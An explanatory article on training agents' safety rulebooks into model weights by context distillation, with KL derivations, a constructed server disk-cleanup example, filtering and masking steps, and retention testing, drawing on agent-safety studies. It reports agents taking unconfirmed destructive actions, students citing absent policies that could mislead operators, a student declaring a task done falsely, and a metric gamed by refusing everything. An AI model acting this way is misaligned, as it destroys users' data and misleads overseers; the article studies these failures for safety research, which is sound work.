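# Training the behavior of safety-prompted AI agents into model weights

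## What it means to train a prompt into a model

Context distillation trains a language model to behave as if a given text were in its prompt, even when the text is absent. Developers have applied it to example conversations, task instructions and reference documents. They could also apply it to the safety rules they give an AI agent, where more is at stake because the agent acts on real systems.

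A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Repeatedly sampling from those probabilities produces a reply. The input text is called the prompt, or context. The model's weights are the numbers inside it that turn a context into probabilities. Training changes the weights but a prompt does not, so a prompt's effect ends when it is removed.

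An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues until the task is done. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a broken project. One quick way is a hard reset in Git, the program that keeps the history of a project's files. The reset returns the files to their last committed version and discards later edits, usually for good. A careful agent lists the uncommitted changes first. Whether an agent does so can depend on its safety prompt, the instructions in its context that tell it how to act carefully. Some safety prompts are a few sentences long, such as one tested in *Mind the GAP* (2026) that begins "Before calling any tool, verify that the requested action is authorized".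 Others, such as a rulebook for operating computer systems, can run to many pages.

Safety prompts make agents safer, but how much varies by model. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), safety instructions raised the rate of safe behavior from 23.6% to 60.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 5.7% to 14.8% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. *SafePro* (2026) tested a safety prompt on three models across 100 professional tasks and found unsafe rates 5–10% lower, though still high. Neither test used a long rulebook, but the results still matter for distillation because an exact copy of a prompted model would fail wherever the prompted model fails.

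### Why a developer might want the behavior without the prompt

The oldest reason to train a prompt into a model is to avoid processing the prompt at every call, since an agent makes many calls per task. This reason is weaker now that providers can store a processed prompt and reuse it. Anthropic's documentation page *Modifying system prompts* explains how many agents can share one stored copy. But a stored prompt still takes up room in the context, which agents fill quickly with files and command output.

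For safety, the more interesting reason is that an agent's prompt may not include the rules. According to the same page, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents includes the prompt written for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. That prompt contains security and safety instructions, but the toolkit's minimal default omits them. A custom prompt replaces the Claude Code prompt entirely, so a developer who forgets to write new rules ships an agent without any. A deployment's prompt can also contradict the rules. Another of the prompts in *Mind the GAP* told the model to call tools proactively and use every tool available, which works against an instruction to stop and verify. Caution trained into the weights would still be present in both cases, but only experiments can show whether it would hold up against a contrary prompt.

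*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that each new context needs its own training run. Training a prompt into weights also makes its rules harder to correct and inspect. A developer can correct a bad rule in a prompt in seconds, and anyone can read the prompt to find out what the rule is.

### The definition

Write $c$ for the rules, $x$ for the input (the task and whatever has happened so far) and $y$ for the output. The teacher is the model with the rules in its context, and it produces outputs with probability $p(y\mid c,x)$. The student has weights $\theta$ and no rules, and produces outputs with probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$. Context distillation adjusts $\theta$ until

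$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\approx p(y\mid c,x)$$

for the inputs in the training set. In ordinary distillation a small model copies a large one. Here, as *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines the method, the same model plays both parts, and the only difference at the start is that the teacher has $c$ in its prompt.

The simplest recipe has two stages, which Thinking Machines' *Prompt Distillation* sets out in its documentation. The teacher answers a set of queries with the prompt in place. The developer then deletes the prompt and fine-tunes the student to predict those answers from the queries alone. (Doing this for an agent takes more steps, because a trajectory also contains text that the tools wrote.)

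Fine-tuning of this kind has an exact interpretation. Its loss is the average negative log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid c,x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Add and subtract $\log p(y\mid c,x)$ inside the brackets, and the loss splits in two:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid c,x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)+H\big(p(\cdot\mid c,x)\big)\Big]$$

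The first term is the forward KL divergence from teacher to student, the average of $\log\frac{p(y\mid c,x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}$ over the teacher's outputs. The second is the teacher's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are. This entropy doesn't depend on $\theta$, so training cannot change it. Lowering the fine-tuning loss therefore lowers the forward KL by the same amount.

Since the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the loss is also a sum over tokens. Yan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RoDeL*, give two common choices for the loss at each token, which are to score the student on the one token the teacher sampled or to compare it with the teacher's full distribution over the vocabulary. On average, both push the student toward the same distribution. But a single recorded trajectory shows only that the teacher checked for unsaved work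 that time, while the full distribution shows how likely it was to check, say 95%. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, argue that training on single tokens changes the student even where it already agrees with the teacher, so it needs many more samples and forgets more of what it knew.

### Forward and reverse KL

Take the hard reset again and suppose that the agent has two options, checking for unsaved work first or resetting at once. The teacher checks with probability 0.95 and the base model with probability 0.30. The forward KL from teacher to base model is

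$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.30}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.70}\approx 1.095-0.132\approx 0.96\text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The reverse KL swaps the two distributions:

$$0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.95}+0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.05}\approx -0.346+1.847\approx 1.50\text{ nats}.$$

Forward KL weights each option by how often the teacher takes it, so nearly all of the 0.96 comes from checks, which the teacher makes and the base model makes too rarely. Reverse KL uses the student's frequencies instead, so the 1.50 comes from unchecked resets, which the base model performs 70% of the time and the teacher almost never. If a stricter teacher checked 99.9% of the time, forward KL would rise only to about 1.20 nats, while reverse KL would rise to about 4.22. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a student more heavily for doing what the teacher avoids.

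Both divergences reach zero when the student checks with probability 0.95. With one yes-or-no choice and a student that is free to match the teacher, the direction affects only how the student changes during training. When the student can't match the teacher everywhere, the direction also affects its final behavior. Forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher does, and reverse KL pushes it to settle on one of the teacher's habits, as Robert and Qader (2026) explain in their review of related methods in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. For example, a teacher might sometimes make a backup before a risky command and sometimes ask the user. A limited student trained with forward KL would spread its probability over both, and perhaps over muddled responses in between. One trained with reverse KL might always ask.

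### Off-policy and on-policy training

Training on text that the teacher produced is off-policy. It is convenient because the developer can collect the trajectories once, inspect them, throw out the bad ones and reuse the rest. But the student never practices recovering from its own mistakes. Suppose the teacher lists uncommitted changes at the third step of nearly every run. The training set then has almost no examples of what a careful agent does at the ninth step after skipping that check. A student that skips it is in a situation its training barely covered, and may make more mistakes as a result. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem of compounding errors in agents that learn by imitation.

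On-policy training starts from the student's own runs. The student attempts the task without the rules, and the teacher, with the rules in its context, assigns probabilities to the next token at each point in what the student wrote. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, combine this with reverse KL:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

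Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the student's output before token $t$. If the student starts to issue a reset without checking first, the teacher gives that continuation a low probability, and training makes it less likely. When the agent has real tools, the student runs commands before it has learned to be careful, so the developer needs a sandbox where those commands can't damage anything valuable.

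On-policy training can use forward KL instead of reverse KL. Robert and Qader describe a method for mathematical reasoning that uses forward KL on text the student generates. The method's inventors found that forward KL gave the strongest gains.

### Where the method came from

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt made their models behave better, but it took up most of an 8,192-token context window and left room for only about 1,500 tokens of other text when they prepared the distillation data.

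Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would have taught something else, and they gave a stark example. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its context expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list does not start a fresh text at 64; it has only learned that lists of this kind are common. By the same logic, fine-tuning an agent on the text of a rulebook makes it more likely to write rulebooks, which isn't the same as following one. So they trained on the loss

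$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

with $p_0$ the initial model, $C$ the fixed prompt and $X$ ordinary text, half of it from the pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. This is forward KL on text that neither teacher nor student wrote. For each token they stored the teacher's 50 most probable continuations and lumped everything else into a 51st category.

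The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many, but not all, of Askell and colleagues' tests. Human raters preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which the researchers treat as weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse. The prompt set a general manner for a chat assistant that used no tools, so the result may not carry over to specific rules about destructive commands.

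*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) turned the technique into a general learning method and tested it on explicit instructions. The teacher received a task description with worked examples, and the student received only the input. Averaged over ten language tasks, the teacher scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The student scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after it, closing about three quarters of the gap while using 11.1 times fewer tokens than the teacher. The paper also showed that a student can learn from material too long for a single prompt if different portions of it are distilled together. The gain was small, from 14.2% to 16.2% on a database-query task, but a long rulebook might need this method.

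### What a model can absorb and what it averages away

If the rules never change, a student can in principle match the teacher perfectly. With $c$ fixed, $p(y\mid c,x)$ depends only on $x$, and a student with enough capacity and data can learn any such function. This holds even when the rules contain conditions. For example, a rulebook might require approval for changes to a live database but not to a test database. It is still one fixed text, and the input shows which database the agent is about to change.

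It is different when the rules vary from case to case and the input gives no sign of which ones apply. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that under forward KL the best possible student is then the average of the teachers:

$$p^{*}(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{c\mid x}\big[p(y\mid c,x)\big]$$

The remaining loss is the conditional mutual information $I(Y;C\mid X)$, which measures how much information the rules provide about the output beyond what the input provides. It is zero when $c$ is fixed, because a constant carries no information.

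Suppose half of the training cases come from a company whose rules make the teacher check before a hard reset with probability 0.95, and half from a company whose rules encourage speed and make it check with probability 0.05. If the inputs from the two companies look alike, the best student checks half the time at both, and about 0.49 nats of loss remain. Reverse KL also leads to a compromise, but it uses a geometric average instead of an arithmetic one. In this symmetrical case, both give one half. A bigger model wouldn't reduce the remaining loss. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this term doesn't depend on the student's weights.

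The average can be worse than anything a sensible agent would do on its own. Weihs and colleagues, who proved an earlier version of the result, illustrate this with a row of four doors. One door gives 1 point to any agent that learns its code. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2 points each. A teacher that knows which door gives 2 points opens it every time. A student that imitates this teacher without knowing which door that is picks among the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, when it could have learned the code and gained 1. In the case of the two companies, the sensible response to not knowing the rules might be to ask, but the student never learns to ask because neither teacher has any reason to.

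Yang and colleagues also found that their student model began to refer to a "reference solution" it had never been given. Only the teacher had seen the reference solution to each mathematics problem. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then fell. This decline may not carry over to training with one fixed rulebook, which is a much easier case than a different hidden text for every problem. But an agent that cited rules absent from its context would be showing a mild form of the student's behavior.

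Adding a cue to the input remedies averaging, but the student may still rely on the wrong cue. Snell and colleagues trained a student to perform one of four tasks according to a number in its prompt. When each task had its own type of input, the student reached 68% accuracy with the right number and 61% with the wrong one, so it was mostly ignoring the number and relying on the input type. After they mixed the input types across tasks, accuracy was 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one. Similarly, if an agent's careful trajectories all involve live databases, it could learn to tie its checks to how those databases look rather than to the danger.

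### Three possible outcomes

Training a rulebook into an agent could have any of three outcomes. The distilled model might behave like the prompted one, so that restoring the rules to its context should change almost nothing, a property that *When Context Returns* (2026) calls context invariance. It might instead generalize beyond the prompt, so that an agent trained to handle files carefully also takes care before it shuts down a server, or starts asking permission for plainly safe actions. Or it might learn only the easiest patterns, such as listing changes before a reset, which is short, frequent and recognizable, and miss rare ones, such as noticing that the only backup is on the disk about to be erased. The loss gives rare decisions little weight: a gap of 0.96 nats in one trajectory out of a hundred adds less than 0.01 nats to the average per trajectory. A low training loss is compatible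 with all three outcomes because it covers only the inputs in the training set. Distinguishing them requires tests on held-out hazards, which are kinds of danger that the training trajectories never contained.

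## From a rulebook to training trajectories: a worked example

The two-stage recipe from Thinking Machines is enough for question answering. Training a rulebook into an agent takes more steps, because an agent's run also changes files and can succeed by luck. Each step can lose some of the caution that the rulebook produced.

Two published pipelines are close to the safety rulebook case, in different ways. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) put a written guide in a model's context, kept the successful runs, removed the guide from them and fine-tuned the same model on the result. Their tasks were simulated household chores, online shopping and grid puzzles, so the guides taught competence rather than caution. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained caution, including a rule to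 confirm before any irreversible action. But they left the rules in the prompt and trained on scripted demonstrations instead of a prompted model's own runs. Predictions about a long rulebook for servers are therefore partly inferred from these two pipelines.

### The task and the rulebook

The example used from here on is constructed. A user tells an agent that the disk of a database server is nearly full and asks it to free 30 GB. Four things take up most of the space:

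- 22 GB of old application logs, which would compress to 2 GB
- 6 GB of cached installation packages, which the server can download again
- 35 GB in a directory called `old_dumps`, holding copies of the database that may or may not exist elsewhere
- 12 GB of write-ahead log, which the database needs to recover from a crash but which is easy to mistake for ordinary logs

Compressing the old logs and clearing the cache frees 26 GB, which is 4 GB short. Deleting `old_dumps` meets the target with one command.

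The rulebook requires the agent to identify the environment, list before deleting, prefer reversible steps, try a dry run (a preview that changes nothing), stay in scope, and ask before anything irreversible. Real rulebooks are similar. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes one that requires confirmation before an agent deletes files, drops database tables or kills processes, unless the user has asked it to work more autonomously. Any training set made from such rules has to include both cases where the agent asks for confirmation and cases where it may proceed without it.

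Cleanup is a good test because ordinary wording can make it dangerous. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) grouped the small wording changes that had led computer-using agents to cause harm on innocent requests. In 100 of these changes (22.9%), the request stressed a clean or minimal result, sometimes with pressure to save space, and agents treated backups and source files as clutter.

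### Building the tasks

The developer needs many variants of the task, some with the danger in different places and some with no danger at all. If the agent questions the user in every cleanup in the training set, the student may learn to ask whether or not there is any danger. So each dangerous task is paired with a version that calls for no extra caution. Here, that version adds one sentence to the request: "The contents of `old_dumps` are also on the archive server, so delete them." The user has now given the permission that the rulebook requires, so the agent should delete the directory without asking again.

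Several recent benchmarks contain pairs of this kind. *AgentBoundary* (2026) turns each harmful task into four versions with the same topic and tools, varying only what the agent has permission to do and what the consequences would be. *SEAM* (2026) pairs every hazardous task with a benign version, and adds another that makes the hazard explicit by changing a single sentence. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compares prompts that are identical except for a block about consent. In that comparison, removing the explicit statement of scope raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). A training set in which every request states what is off limits would therefore teach little about requests that leave it unstated, and users rarely state it.

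The main loss at this step is the agent's behavior in situations the developer did not think of. Kovalenko and Redchych's training tasks never included two contacts with the same first name. In tests with such contacts, the trained model never asked which one the user meant, and it invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting-scheduling tasks. It had learned to confirm deletions and outgoing emails, but not to ask about ambiguous names.

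### Sampling with the rulebook present

The developer runs the model on each task, with the rulebook in its prompt, inside a disposable copy of the server. In a careful run, the agent might first print the host name and find that it is on the live server. It then lists the largest directories, recognizes the write-ahead log and leaves it alone. It compresses the old logs instead of deleting them, and previews the cache cleanup before performing it. Finally, it reports that 26 GB are free and asks whether `old_dumps` exists anywhere else.

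To answer the agent's question, Kovalenko and Redchych used a scripted user, a simple program that approves the agent's proposals, answers one request for a missing detail and ends the exchange in all other cases. Without these replies, an agent that stopped to ask would never finish its task, and a filter on task success would discard the runs that followed the rule.

The recordings also rarely show how to get out of a dangerous state, because careful teachers seldom reach one. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work on the command line, says that training on successful runs leaves out recovery, rollback and diagnosis after wrong assumptions. Suppose the student deletes a log that a running program still has open. Linux does not release the space until the program closes the file, so the disk still looks full. A student that has never seen this may conclude that it hasn't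 deleted enough and start deleting files in the next directory.

One way to fill the gap is to give a model one of the agent's failed runs, along with a verifier's comments, and ask for a corrected trajectory, as *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) does. But a corrected run may avoid the mistake instead of repairing the damage, so some runs should start after the damage has happened. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) built 50 test scenarios in which an agent has already caused harm and the next one has to limit it. A developer could build training tasks the same way. On-policy training also helps, because the student's own mistakes take it into states that the teacher avoids.

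### Filtering the runs

Not every run made with the rulebook present is good, so the developer first checks whether it succeeded. A run succeeds if 30 GB are free, or if the agent stopped at 26 GB with a sensible question that the scripted user then answered. The developer then compares snapshots of the server from before and after the run. The only differences should be compressed logs and an empty cache. If `old_dumps` is also gone, the record must contain the user's permission.

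Kovalenko and Redchych automated this kind of check. Each of their tools has a label for its effect, such as "read" or "destructive". A verifier replays the agent's calls from a fresh start and rejects any run that changed something outside the goal or took a destructive action without a confirmed proposal. This requires no human labels or second model as a judge, but the developer has to be able to rebuild the environment. *SkillCore* (2026) trains on recordings of real users' sessions, and replay is usually impossible for such data because the environments can't readily be reconstructed.

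Comparing snapshots from only the start and end of a run misses reckless actions that happen to do no harm. An agent might run a reckless delete command that matched no files, and the snapshots would show no damage. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a stricter rule, in which a detector checks for forbidden events after every action and a single forbidden event marks the whole trajectory as unsafe. This rule would catch the delete command only if the developer had listed it as forbidden. Training on filtered runs can also pass on traits that no filter checks for.

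Filtering seems worth the effort. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) generated 32,787 pairs of trajectories and kept 28,705 safe ones after checking them with its model for judging whether an agent's run was safe. It then fine-tuned an agent on a mixture of safe trajectories and ordinary tool use. The agent's score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 57.5% to 31.9% with unfiltered safety data, and to 20.3% with filtered data. These were mostly requests that an agent should refuse, which is a different problem from doing a legitimate job carelessly.

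The drawback of filtering is that it favors easy tasks. With the guide in its context, the smaller of Liu and colleagues' two models produced 1,213 successful trajectories from 1,920 household tasks but only 497 from 1,920 shopping tasks. Suppose the cleanup set has 400 tasks with an obvious danger and 100 with a hidden one, and the teacher passes 90% of the former and 30% of the latter. The filter keeps 360 and 30, so tasks with hidden dangers fall from 20% of the original set to under 8% of the training data. The developer can restore the balance by sampling the hard tasks more often, but this doesn't help with tasks the teacher never gets right.

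Filtering can also make the student better than its teacher. On the household tasks, Liu and colleagues' smaller model succeeded 39.4% of the time on its own, 67.5% with the guide in its prompt, and 83.9% after training, with no guide. Part of the gain came from training on successful runs, since 773 of them made without a guide raised the success rate to 54.7%. The same number of guided runs raised it to 82.5%, so the guide mattered more than the filter. A safety rulebook might show the same pattern if the filter can detect careful runs as reliably as it detects finished chores.

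### Removing the rulebook and its traces

The developer deletes the rulebook from each recorded prompt but keeps the ordinary system prompt, which describes the agent's role, tools and output format. The student should be trained with that system prompt because it will run with it when deployed.

If the rulebook stays in the prompts during training and is dropped only afterwards, a model that can already follow the rules when it sees them has little to learn from the examples. Liu and colleagues compared training with and without a guide in the prompts, again testing without it. On the household tasks, their smaller model reached 76.3% when the training prompts kept the guide and 83.9% when they left it out. The gap was much wider, 51.8% against 80.3%, when they trained only a small set of added weights, using a less resource-intensive method called LoRA.

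Some developers remove most of the text instead of all of it. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) dropped each section of their hints with probability 0.9, so that the model would keep attending to its prompt. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) replaces a long policy with a short identifier, which lets one model hold several policies and recall the right one. The drawback for a safety rulebook is that if the agent's caution depends on the identifier, a developer who forgets to include it gets an agent without that caution.

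The teacher's references to the rulebook remain in the trajectories after the rulebook is deleted. For example, a teacher may write "according to the rulebook, I should list the files first", and training then rewards the student for citing a document it cannot see. Liu and colleagues found such references in 18.3–75.4% of successful teacher runs, depending on the task and the model. After training on these runs, the students cited missing guidance in 12.2–46.0% of test runs.

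When the researchers told a teacher not to mention the guide, the share of its runs that referred to the guide rose from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because the teacher now cited that instruction. Searching for words like "guide" also worked badly, since a shopping page or a task may use the same words for unrelated reasons. The researchers succeeded with a small classifier that scores each sentence on how much more likely the guide made it and on what the sentence is about. Both scores are needed because the guide also makes "I should list the files" more likely, and that sentence should stay.

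Liu and colleagues then masked the sentences that the classifier flagged, which kept them in the context but excluded them from the loss. Across models and tasks, this cut the references in test runs by 72.5–94.6% without a significant drop in task success. For the smaller model, it required masking only 0.08–1.21% of the tokens. Unmasked students that later went through reinforcement learning on task success still made references at 69–86% of their earlier rate, since a run can succeed whether or not the cited document exists.

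This can mislead a server agent's operator, who may read "the policy allows deleting dumps older than 30 days," take it for a real policy, and approve the deletion.

Facts about a particular site are harder to remove. Suppose the rulebook also contains the line "nightly copies of all dumps go to the archive server". Given this line, the teacher treats `old_dumps` as redundant and proposes deleting it without further checks. The line is true in every training run, so the student can learn it and will then propose the same unchecked deletion at a company that has no archive server. Masking the sentence that mentions the archive doesn't solve this, because the loss still includes the hasty proposal that follows.

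Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observed a related failure in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*. They trained agents on-policy to match a teacher that had a private instruction for each task. In one run, the student reproduced the teacher's brisk two-step structure and confident finish, but it called the wrong interface, declared the task complete before computing anything and submitted a variable it had never set. Agents trained this way could end up performing worse than the untrained base model. One fixed rulebook is an easier case than a private instruction for every task, but a rulebook full of local facts has some of the same problem once the agent works elsewhere. A sensible precaution would be to train only the procedures into the weights and leave the local facts in a file that both teacher and student must open, though I know of no test of this in the present setting.

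### Choosing what the student learns to predict

The student should read the tool outputs in a trajectory, such as directory listings and error messages, but not learn to produce them, because an agent that has practiced writing directory listings may invent one instead of running the command. The developer therefore leaves tool outputs in the context and excludes them from the loss. *AgentTune* (2026) measured the effect on small models trained on a larger model's runs to answer legal questions. On one benchmark, the student answered 45.8% of questions correctly at the first attempt when the loss excluded tool outputs and 41.0% when it covered everything. On another, the figures were 55.4% and 49.5%.

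The developer also mixes in ordinary data, because training on careful runs alone can damage the model's other skills. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on agent safety data cut its score on multi-turn tool use from 64% to 17%.

Ordinary data can also change a model's behavior in unwanted ways. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless web tasks, and the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose from 32.9% to 64.4%. Kovalenko and Redchych had the opposite problem because some of their public data contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that". Their model's accuracy on a standard test of tool calls fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, and filtering out those examples brought it back to 84.8%. A large share of benign data does not guarantee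 that useful behavior survives. The *AgentDoG 1.5* mixture included 50,000 benign runs, yet training on it lowered success on one set of benign tasks from 49.4% to 6.1%. Training on the benign runs alone lowered it to 25.0%.

### How much the caution weighs in training

Suppose the agent generates 12,000 tokens in a cleanup run, and 60 of them determine whether it checks `old_dumps` or deletes it. Those 60 tokens are 0.5% of the terms in the loss. The other tokens are routine, such as command syntax and progress reports.

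The 0.5% figure understates the decisive tokens' influence, because tokens that the model already predicts well produce little gradient. If the student assigns probability $p$ to the recorded token, the derivative of $-\log p$ with respect to that token's raw score is $p-1$. Its magnitude is 0.02 for a token predicted at 0.98 and 0.70 for one predicted at 0.30. If all 60 decisive tokens start at 0.30 and the other 11,940 at 0.98, the decisive ones contribute 42 of a total of about 281, or 15%. But once the agent has begun to write a command that lists files, the rest of the command is easy to predict. If only five tokens start at 0.30, their share is about 1.4%. This measure is crude because it ignores the gradients' directions, but it shows why the loss can be low when training has barely changed the decision. Su and colleagues' measurements also suggest that an instruction's influence is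 concentrated, with a single turn standing out in 78% of the successful guided runs they examined.

Small gaps at each decision also add up over a run. Suppose a safe cleanup takes five checks and the student makes each one 95% of the time. If the misses are independent, it makes all five in $0.95^5\approx 77\%$ of runs. A teacher that makes each check 99% of the time makes all five in 95% of runs, so a difference of 4 percentage points per check becomes 18 points per run. If the student's misses tend to fall in the same runs, the gap per run is smaller.

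### Testing the result

The test compares the base model and the distilled model, each with and without the rulebook. All four conditions keep the ordinary system prompt. The developer runs them on tasks with familiar hazards, such as new cleanup tasks, and on tasks with held-out hazards. If the training runs all involved deleting files, a held-out task might ask the agent to speed up a slow database, where the quick fix is to terminate other people's queries.

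Continuing the constructed example, suppose the rates of harmful actions are these:

| Condition | Familiar hazards | Held-out hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no rulebook | 20% | 20% |
| Base model with rulebook (prompted model) | 5% | 8% |
| Distilled model, no rulebook | 8% | 17% |
| Distilled model with rulebook | 5% | 8% |

A base rate of 20% is plausible for tasks designed to tempt an agent. In *SNARE* (2026), which searches for scenarios that lead coding agents to take unauthorized actions, 19.51% of benign tasks elicited such actions. The rate in everyday use could be far lower.

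Retention is the share of the rulebook's benefit that survives its removal:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\text{base rate}-\text{distilled rate}}{\text{base rate}-\text{prompted rate}}$$

On familiar hazards it is $(20-8)/(20-5)=0.8$, and on held-out hazards it is $(20-17)/(20-8)=0.25$. A developer who tested only new cleanup tasks would think the training had mostly worked. The last row of the table shows that the distilled model can still follow the rulebook when it has one, so putting the rules back would fix the failures on held-out hazards.

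Retention can exceed 1 if filtering makes the student safer than its teacher, and it turns negative if training makes the model less safe than it was before. It is also easy to game, since an agent that refuses every task does no harm and scores $20/15\approx 1.33$. The test should therefore include the harmless twins as well.

Kovalenko and Redchych found that training reduced unconfirmed destructive calls on familiar tasks but increased them on unfamiliar ones. On 498 office tasks like those in training, the base model made 94 such calls and the trained model made none. On 547 online shop tasks with tools that were absent from training, the base model made 7 and two trained versions made 24 and 37. The trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 purchase tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to confirm based on tool names. When they labeled each tool's effect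 in its description and renamed the tools in a third of their own training runs, the count only fell from 24 to 19. The rules stayed in the prompt throughout, so these numbers don't measure whether the behavior lasts without them, but they make a low score on held-out hazards plausible.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the distilled model completes 300 cleanup runs without a harmful deletion. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have a $0.99^{300}\approx 4.9\%$ chance of doing this. The result therefore rules out rates much above 1% at the usual 95% confidence, but it can't distinguish a rate of 0.5% from zero. In general, no failures in $n$ runs gives an upper bound of about $3/n$, so lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. For an agent that performs 10,000 cleanups a year, a 1% failure rate would mean about 100 harmful deletions.

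Comparisons need large samples too. Having an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a distilled rate of 8% and a prompted rate of 5% takes roughly 1,060 runs of each model. Retention estimates are even noisier because they combine three uncertain rates. With 300 runs per condition, the 95% interval is about 0.55 to 1.05 for the familiar score of 0.8 and about −0.21 to 0.71 for the held-out score of 0.25. The held-out result is therefore compatible with retaining none of the prompt's benefit or most of it. With 3,000 runs per condition, the held-out interval narrows to about 0.10 to 0.40.

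These calculations treat the runs as independent. Three hundred runs spread over ten server setups provide much less evidence about behavior on a new setup than 300 runs on 300 different setups would, so building new scenarios usually helps more than repeating old ones.

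## Agents trained to work without their written hints

Agents can largely be trained to keep the benefit of long instructions about doing a job well after those instructions are removed. Researchers have mostly tested this kind of instruction, where the task score directly measures whether the training worked. None of the experiments below measured destructive actions, so we can only infer from them whether an agent would stay careful without its safety instructions.

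### Coaching an agent through hints

Alakuijala and colleagues trained an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B in three rounds of coaching. In the first round, a person watches the agent attempt training tasks and writes hints that address its errors. The hints include tool documentation, step-by-step strategies and reminders, such as listing the files in a folder before reading any of them. The teacher then attempts each task with the hints for that kind of task in its prompt, and the student learns to act the same way without them. If $s$ is the task and everything that has happened so far, $a$ is the agent's next piece of reasoning and code, and $h_1(s)$ is the set of hints, training minimizes the forward KL

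$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_1}(a\mid s,h_1(s))\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_2}(a\mid s)\big)$$

from the teacher $\pi_{\theta_1}$ to the student $\pi_{\theta_2}$, token by token along the teacher's trajectories. The loss leaves out tool outputs.

In later rounds, the student runs the training tasks without hints, and the researchers look through its failures for recurring errors, such as forgetting to remove duplicate names from a list. For each error, they write a description and a corrective hint. A language model uses the description to find the steps where the error occurs. At each of those steps, the latest version of the agent acts as the teacher: it sees the corrective hint and writes a better action, which the student then learns to produce without the hint. This combines on-policy and off-policy training, because the student learns from the teacher's actions in situations the student reached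 itself.

The researchers used two sets of tasks. ToolQA has 1,076 questions that require looking things up in databases and documents, and OfficeBench has 286 office jobs involving email, calendars and spreadsheets. They held back 30% of each for testing and compared the student with two strong general models of 2024, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3:

| Agent | Hints in the prompt | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
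|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (teacher) | For this kind of task only | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | For all tasks | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | For all tasks | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o | For all tasks | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Student, round 1 | None | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Student, round 2 | None | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| Student, round 3 | None | 97.9% | 90.3% |

With only the documentation for the right tools, Llama scored 66.1% on ToolQA and 17.2% on OfficeBench. The other hints raised those scores, and the first-round student kept about 83% and 91% of the gains even though it no longer had the documentation. Putting every hint in one prompt (second row) lowered Llama's scores by 8.5 and 7.8 points. The student learned from a teacher that saw only the relevant hints, and after the first round it had avoided 3.4 and 1.5 points of that loss. The later rounds, with their corrective hints, made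 up the rest. A developer could likewise give the teacher only the parts of a rulebook relevant to each training task.

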